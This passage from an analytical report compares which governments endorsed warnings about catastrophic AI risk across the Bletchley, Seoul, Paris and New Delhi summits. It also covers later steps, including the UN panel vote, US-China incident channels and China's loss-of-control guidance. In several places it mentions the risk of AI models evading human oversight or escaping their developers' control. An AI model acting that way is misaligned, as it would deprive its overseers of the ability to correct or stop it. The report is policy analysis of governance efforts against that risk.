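Pakistan, Argentina and Vietnam have signed none of the texts. Pakistan's hostile relations with India are enough to explain its absence from New Delhi, but not from the other three. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit confirmed governments and organisations* lists an Argentine university, the National University of Córdoba, but not Argentina's government. An academic could therefore take part in the summit while their country's government had no say in the declaration.

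South Africa is on the Paris lists of 11 February but on no others. *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit*, from the Washington think tank New America, names it among the endorsers, presumably based on one of those lists. If South Africa did at first agree to the Paris text, it would be wrong to treat it as a country that wanted nothing to do with the summits.

According to New America, Barbados has also taken part without signing any of the declarations. Its technology minister, Marsha Caddle, gave the keynote speech at an official side event in Paris.

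Nigeria's absence from the New Delhi signatories is odd, given that it signed at the first three summits and helped found the public-interest AI platform in Paris. It was still interested in regulating AI. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that four bills on the subject, merged into one package, passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives in December 2024. Nigeria has apparently not explained why it didn't endorse the New Delhi declaration.

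Okolo and Raji also list 13 African countries that had adopted or drafted AI strategies by July 2025. Six of them (Algeria, Benin, Ghana, Lesotho, Tunisia and Zambia) have signed none of the summit texts. Six of the African countries on the New Delhi list, including Botswana and Tanzania, are not among the 13. Signing a declaration is evidently a poor measure of how much attention a government pays to AI.

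### India's two priorities

India accepted the Bletchley warning and the more specific Seoul wording on biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. Singh and colleagues write that by the time India hosted a summit, it had "moved beyond the discourse on frontier AI, its safety, and risks" towards practical uses and wider access.

Singh and colleagues write that one of the summit's working groups proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for the Global South, which supports DGA's report that the Trusted AI Commons once had that name. They interpret the proposal as a sign that India wanted to stay in the discussion about safety, even though it did not push to include the word "safety" in the declaration.

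They also think New Delhi established that spreading AI's benefits is a legitimate aim of global cooperation, and not one of the "secondary concerns to be addressed after the questions of safety". A government could agree with this argument about priorities and still believe that AI might cause a catastrophe. Modi's remarks in Paris suggest that he was not very worried about superhuman AI, but his government has never withdrawn its earlier signatures.

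The case for putting access first rests on large differences in resources. Okolo and Raji report that 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67 per cent worldwide, and that the United States has almost half the world's data centres. Companies in richer countries also build most of the leading models, often with training data that represents other regions poorly. In a speech in Paris, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", with most developing countries "left out in the cold".

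### Kenya, Rwanda and Brazil

Kenya and Rwanda have accepted every version of the risk language, from "catastrophic" at Bletchley to "potential security aspects" in New Delhi. At Seoul, the ministers also promised to strengthen joint research and specialist training with developing countries and to encourage those countries to join discussions on governance. They wanted safety tests to take account of "cultural and linguistic diversity". Kenyan and Rwandan officials could have valued these passages and also found the paragraphs on severe risk reasonable, and it is unclear from the signatures which mattered more.

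Kenya and Rwanda both gained something more concrete in Paris. Kenya became a founding member of the public-interest AI platform, along with four other countries from the Global South. The signatories listed the AI summit in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, first among the events they looked forward to, and they acknowledged the African Union's strategy on AI. Neither government had to give up its earlier position on risk in return.

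Brazil has accepted less of the risk language. It signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul, so it has endorsed the general warning about catastrophic harm but not Seoul's two specific examples. In Paris it joined the other signatories in praising both summits for advancing cooperation on safety. This suggests Brazil did not strongly object to the Seoul agenda, although diplomats often don't contest praise for past meetings.

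The best evidence that African governments rank other dangers higher is the African Union's AI strategy, published in July 2024. Okolo and Raji summarize its four categories of risk as follows.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Environmental | Electronic waste, carbon emissions, data centres' use of water |
| System-level | Bias, discrimination, failures of data protection |
| Structural | Unemployment, gender inequality, unequal access to AI |
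| Risks to African values | Misinformation, harm to democracy and human rights, loss of local knowledge |

In this summary, none of the categories covers terrorists making weapons or models escaping human control. The strategy appeared only two months after Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the Seoul wording on those dangers. Governments were evidently willing to recognise severe risks in a text drafted elsewhere, but they started with more local problems when they wrote their own strategy. Pollution from mining and oil, which Okolo and Raji mention, helps explain why the environment is so prominent.

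Most African governments have no influence over how companies train frontier models, but they can regulate data centres or protect personal data. A strategy meant to guide their own policies would naturally prioritise what they can change, without denying the other risks.

### Would more of them have signed the early warnings?

The few developing countries at Bletchley signed the early texts at about the same rate as the other countries there. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* lists eight low- and middle-income countries from the Global South at Bletchley: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Türkiye. All eight signed there, and seven of them signed the Ministerial Statement at Seoul. Of the other 20 Bletchley countries, 18 signed at Seoul, and China and Ireland did not.

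These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that poorer countries reject concern about catastrophic risk. But the group is only eight countries, and Britain did not choose them at random. It may have picked governments that were already interested in AI or on good terms with London. Signing also required very little of these governments, as it did of most signatories to these texts.

Hardly any other developing countries had the chance to sign the Bletchley or Seoul texts. The only new signatories at Seoul were Mexico and New Zealand, and Britain had already invited New Zealand to Bletchley. Thirty countries signed at least one of the two texts. There is no sign that anyone asked the other 163 members of the United Nations, which include most of Africa, Asia and Latin America, to sign either.

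Of the 25 New Delhi endorsers from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, only Kenya, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and Mexico had signed an earlier text that mentions severe or catastrophic harm. The other 20 signed a milder text because that was the one presented to them. Their signatures do not show whether Peru and Tanzania, for instance, are as worried about AI-assisted weapons as Chile and Kenya are.

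Even specialists can overlook how invitations affected who signed. Singh and colleagues describe India as a "notable omission" at Seoul, along with China, Russia, South Africa and Brazil. They base this on the leaders' declaration, but India did not take part in the leaders' session and signed the ministers' statement the next day.

According to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), the New Delhi summit was the first in the series that was not invitation-only. Singh and colleagues report delegations from more than 100 countries, so at least ten countries sent a delegation but did not endorse the declaration. A country's absence from the list of signatories is therefore somewhat better evidence of its government's choice than it was at Bletchley, although it does not show the reason for that choice.

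Attending the summits did not guarantee influence, however. The Southampton commentary on Bletchley described non-government participation from the Global South as "middling at best", with many more European and American representatives. Alanoca and Okolo similarly complain that civil society groups were largely missing from the main discussions in New Delhi, while technology executives set much of the tone. They also cite Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, who criticized the summit's dates for clashing with the start of Ramadan. The clash may have kept some participants from Muslim countries away, though the Saudi and Emirati delegations attended.

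The Geneva summit could be a fairer test if Switzerland put wording like the Seoul ministerial statement's to all the governments that came to New Delhi. Poorer countries would also need to be able to take part in the drafting. Alanoca and Okolo expect visas and Geneva's high prices to be barriers and want the organisers to help the participants who need it most.

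## What the same states did outside the summits

Thirty countries and the EU have endorsed a summit text that names catastrophic or severe risk from AI. The countries are the 28 from Bletchley, plus New Zealand and Mexico. No government has endorsed such wording at a summit since May 2024, because the hosts in Paris and New Delhi did not offer any. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, but that text already existed.

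| Warning endorsed | Countries |
|---|---|
| Bletchley ("catastrophic") and the Seoul Ministerial Statement ("severe") | 26: Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
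| Bletchley only | 3: Brazil, China, Ireland |
| Seoul only | 1: Mexico |

The EU endorsed both texts, so another 21 member states accepted the warnings indirectly. Of the 98 countries that have signed at least one summit text, 47 have never accepted either warning, directly or through the EU.

The 30 signatures required very little of the signatories, and all are now more than two years old. The United States and Britain have changed governments since Bletchley. States' actions elsewhere are a better guide to what they think now, although governments also vote, set budgets and make bilateral deals for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

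### Backing the International AI Safety Report

The most direct follow-up to the Bletchley warning is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The same 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated experts to the panel that advised on the report's first full edition, published in January 2025. The countries included China, Brazil and Ireland, which had not signed the Ministerial Statement, and Mexico, which had not been at Bletchley. The figure of 30 contributing countries in the official Seoul programme is therefore probably connected to this panel.

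Nominating an adviser commits a government to very little. Bengio's team of independent experts had the final say on the report's content, which does not necessarily reflect the views of the governments that supported it. Still, the report discusses biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in far more detail than any summit text, and a government that thought these dangers were imaginary would have had little reason to help. For most of the 30 governments, taking part modestly confirms the position they signed. It is most informative about China, because it supports the view that any objection China had at Seoul was not to the subject itself.

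The United States did not back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed this to TIME. The US government seems to have given no public reason. Britain, China and the EU were among the backers.

The American decision not to back the safety report weakens the country's signatures at Bletchley and Seoul more than its refusal in Paris did, because the report, unlike the Paris Statement, deals with catastrophic risk at length. The report makes no policy recommendations, so the administration could not have been objecting to new rules. It may have disliked the word "safety" in the title or the idea of a joint international assessment, but neither objection would mean it disputed the findings.

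### The network of safety institutes

Testing frontier models costs more than nominating an expert, since a government has to hire engineers and persuade companies to give them access. The leaders at Seoul had wanted to connect the public bodies that do this testing. The US government brought those bodies together in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) credits the United States with promoting the network and with international work on joint testing.

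The founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. All of them had signed the Ministerial Statement, and all except Kenya had also joined the leaders' Seoul Declaration. Germany and Italy, the other two countries in the leaders' session, took part only through the EU.

Membership confirms that these nine countries were willing to do some of what they had signed. It would be unfair to call the other 21 insincere, since most of them have no frontier developer to test, and India set up its own safety institute without being a founding member of the network. China's absence is little evidence of its view of the risks, because its delegation in Paris reportedly saw the institutes as an American project to set standards without China.

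The members have since moved away from the word "safety", as the summit texts did. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that December.

The American centre kept the job of testing models for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Weapons are the first of the two severe risks in the Seoul statement, which the Biden administration signed, so the Trump administration's practice is consistent with the statement on that point. The testing does not show whether the Trump administration takes the second risk, a model that evades human oversight, equally seriously.

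### The vote on the UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the two AI bodies that the Paris signatories had backed, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they are to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts.

On 12 February 2026, nine days before India released the New Delhi Declaration, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's 40 nominees to the artificial intelligence panel. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against them, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

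Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, along with Russia, China and many developing countries. Of the 30 countries that have endorsed a warning about severe or catastrophic risk, only the United States voted against it and only Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to an expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

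Several governments explained their positions that day. These positions are easiest to interpret alongside what those governments did in Paris a year earlier.

| Country | Paris Statement, February 2025 | UN panel, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Refused to sign | Voted against; called the panel and the Dialogue an overreach |
| United Kingdom | Refused to sign | Asked the panel to publish its working procedures |
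| Israel | Did not sign | Joined an EU statement welcoming the panel |
| Iran | Did not sign | Wanted the panel to hear the "voice of developing countries" |
| China | Signed | Wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" |
| Mexico | Signed | Praised the balance of the membership; regretted the vote |
| Ukraine | Signed | Supported the panel; abstained on the names |

Israel had no objection to the UN panel in 2026, so the UN's role is unlikely to explain why it did not sign in Paris. The same is probably true of Britain. Its representative said that independence, rigour and a range of perspectives would make the panel legitimate and widely used, and did not question whether the UN should have one. Britain and the United States were clearly further apart on global governance than their joint refusal to sign in Paris suggested.

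The American representative said she objected "with sovereignty in mind". She told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not to "regulate or stifle" a technology that she said would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, but her objection fits what Kratsios told the New Delhi summit a week later. In the UN's summary of her remarks, she did not discuss whether AI is dangerous.

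The American vote on the panel is also partly evidence of how Washington viewed the UN in general. At the August 2025 meeting that set up the panel, according to the United Nations, the United States cast the only vote against an unrelated text, adopted 114 to 1, on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The panel vote therefore confirms what the US refusal to sign in Paris suggested about its view of global governance, but does not change what its signatures at Bletchley and Seoul show.

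A vote in favour also reveals little about whether a government feared catastrophe. It could have voted for the panel because it feared a loss of control, wanted a say in who assesses AI, or was voting with the rest of its bloc. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries that includes India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The bloc's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) welcomed the nominations and asked for regional and academic diversity. Uruguay also talked about public services, education and health.

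Spain's representative came closest to connecting the vote with the risks. Spain and Costa Rica had led the negotiations on the panel, and he argued that AI "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". The United States rejects that position, which goes further than the Bletchley Declaration, where each country kept its own policy.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. It coincided with AI for Good, a UN event about uses of AI that had a record number of visitors, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026). Governments make statements at the Dialogue, and the co-chairs write a summary rather than a text for governments to sign, so taking part commits them to even less than endorsing a declaration.

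It did not bring governments much closer together. Later that month, Brookings published a briefing guide titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). In September, the Center on International Cooperation, a New York research group, wrote in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that governments and companies still disagreed about the risks, the necessary safeguards and who should set them.

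The first item on that list does not show whether the states that signed at Bletchley still agree on the risks. The Dialogue was open to all 193 UN members, most of which had never been asked to accept the Bletchley warning, so the disagreement there may not have come from the original signatories.

### What Chinese documents say about loss of control

China's domestic documents are better evidence than its diplomacy because Chinese officials and companies have to work with them. In September 2024, four months after China did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement, a national standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. A second version followed in September 2025. Both versions are nonbinding guidance, and both cover the dangers that AI could escape human control and that it could help people obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The second version makes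 preventing loss of control one of its basic principles.

These are very close to the two severe risks that the Seoul ministers named. China declined to endorse the wording in Seoul but later published its own version twice.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China addressed to other countries, came between the two, in July 2025. Zeng and colleagues treat the framework, the action plan and the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 as one body of policy, and say that it includes guidelines to address "the risks of technological loss of control". Their work comes from an expert programme of the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, and is not a government document. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax, so they had some reason to present Chinese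 policy favourably.

The same experts also want a UN-centred global framework and complain that export controls and "zero-sum" thinking leave less room for cooperation. China had made both points before Bletchley. Since then, its concern about loss of control has become more specific, but its demands about who should be in charge have hardly changed.

Xi Jinping made the most prominent Chinese statement of 2026 at the White House on 24 September. Speaking next to the American president, he said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The phrase is nearly the same as one in the 2023 initiative, which a ministry published rather than the head of state.

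All this is stronger evidence that China stands by what it signed at Bletchley than anything it has done at a summit since. However, "loss of control" can describe an ordinary malfunction as well as a model that resists its operators, and written guidance doesn't show how strictly Chinese developers test their models.

### Trump and Xi in Washington

Concern about catastrophic risk had also reached the top of the agenda for that September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Business Times described the meeting as the first time Trump and Xi had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. They responded differently. Earlier that day, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took to mean he still opposed guardrails.

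The White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The announcement did not define an incident. In talks before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. That would presumably cover a major cyberattack, and it might cover a model that had escaped its developers' control.

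The headline of CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) presented the deal as a safety measure. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, thought the visit might come to look like a "fatal blunder" because the two governments and the AI industry had chosen "ceremony over action". The arrangements were still taking shape two months later, when a Brookings event on 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), was about how the two countries were "moving forward" with the dialogue and the channel.

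As Prescott says, neither government accepted any limit on what its companies may build. But a channel for incidents only makes sense if both sides think a serious one could happen. This is the clearest sign that the Trump administration, which had withheld its support from the safety report in February, has not simply abandoned the warning its predecessor signed at Bletchley. It also goes further on risk, however vaguely, than anything the two countries agreed on in New Delhi.

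### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

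Two years earlier, in Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans rather than AI would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, China had resisted saying this in public, while the Biden administration had adopted a similar rule for itself the month before. Two months before Lima, China had declined to endorse the multilateral text on military AI in Seoul. China seems more willing to accept such a principle directly from Washington than from a conference hosted by an American ally.

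| Meeting | What the leaders reportedly agreed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans, not AI, decide on using nuclear weapons | Covers nuclear weapons only |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | No definition of an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Unclear which decisions, and what taking part means |

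The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the one in Lima but much less precise. Describing it in a single interview, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the other two might not.

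"Involved" is also a weak word, since it covers both an officer who approves a computer's recommendation after five seconds and one who spends an hour checking it. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. It would also be very difficult to verify, since a foreign inspector can't easily tell from a weapon whether a person gave the order.

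The account comes only from the American side, and a recent disagreement gives reason to be careful with American descriptions of what China has agreed to. After the September visit, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice of term, and kept using "AI". That disagreement was trivial, but a similar one over what counts as a "major military operation" would be serious.

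The understanding did not slow the competition. Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

The Shenzhen understanding is weaker evidence about the summit signatures than the September agreement. The summit texts exclude military AI, and the Bletchley warning concerned models that might escape human control, not armies that might choose to give it up. The understanding confirms that both governments accept the principle of human control in military AI, where giving it up would be most tempting. It does not show whether either would restrain a civilian developer for the same reason.

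### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to adopt an agreement on AI while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. His office calls it the Manchester Compact. Burnham first described the idea in September 2026, when he said that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China would let it act as an "honest broker". He also said he did not want to be a "doom-monger" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

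By 30 November Burnham was more alarmed, and told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He quoted a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which was "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute also warned that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported these remarks. In May 2024, the institute's tests had found that AI systems had little capacity for unsupervised work.

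Burnham was also concerned about current threats. He told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that attackers had apparently used AI in an attack on the ministry that pays British pensions.

This reaffirms what Britain signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and makes it even less plausible that Britain refused to sign in Paris because it doubted the danger. It fits slightly less well with Britain's domestic record. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI. For now, he is asking other countries to agree to something that Parliament has not yet required of British companies.

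The compact would rest on principles of human control, transparency, independent verification and shared benefits. If the final text keeps the principle of human control, a host will have offered a large group of governments wording about losing control of AI for the first time since Seoul. Sixteen of the G20's 19 member countries endorsed such a warning at Bletchley or Seoul, but Argentina, Russia and South Africa did not. Russia's answer would be the most interesting of the three, because the country has nuclear weapons and a long-standing interest in military AI.

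The United States will probably be the main obstacle. Stan reported that it has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. After the September visit, Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Trump has called warnings about existential danger a "HOAX", although Burnham says Trump has acknowledged some of the risks. These positions predate the November speech, and the United States might still accept a short list of principles with no institution behind it, as it did in New Delhi.

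China's position is nearly the reverse. Xi has already stated Burnham's principle of human control in public, and a Chinese spokesperson said after the September visit that countries could talk more "to seek consensus" as AI advances. Independent verification would be harder for China to accept, since it did not join the Seoul ministers' promise to promote outside evaluations. It would be hard for the United States too, because most of the companies to be verified are American. If negotiators have to drop something to get both signatures, it will most likely be verification. Like the Bletchley Declaration, the compact would then contain a warning that everyone accepts but no way to check who acts on it.

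Burnham admitted that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit, which is not until November 2027.

### Geneva, June 2027

The next AI summit will be held in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government set out its broad plans in August 2026, Swissinfo reported. Switzerland has endorsed both warnings. It belongs to neither the EU nor the G20, which may make rival governments more willing to accept it as a host.

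Interest in the subject has grown since New Delhi. In October, the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) described AI as "everywhere" at the UN's annual gathering of leaders the month before. This makes it harder for Switzerland to leave severe risk out of the text unnoticed, but also harder to include it, because governments now have firmer positions to defend.

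If Switzerland repeats the New Delhi formula, 90 or more may sign, and the number of countries that have endorsed a severe-risk warning will stay at 30. If the text includes even one sentence from Seoul, such as the one on models that evade human oversight, there are three results to watch for.

- Whether the United States signs. It accepted that sentence under Biden, so a refusal would be the first clear sign that Washington had withdrawn from the warning itself and not just from global governance.
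- Whether China signs. It has published similar language at home, which leaves it little reason to refuse unless the text also includes shared thresholds or tests.
- How many of the 47 countries that have never accepted either warning do so once somebody asks them.

Governments could still skip the Geneva summit or fail to get approval to sign in time, as several probably did in Paris. Switzerland could reduce that problem by circulating the wording early and asking those that don't sign to explain why.
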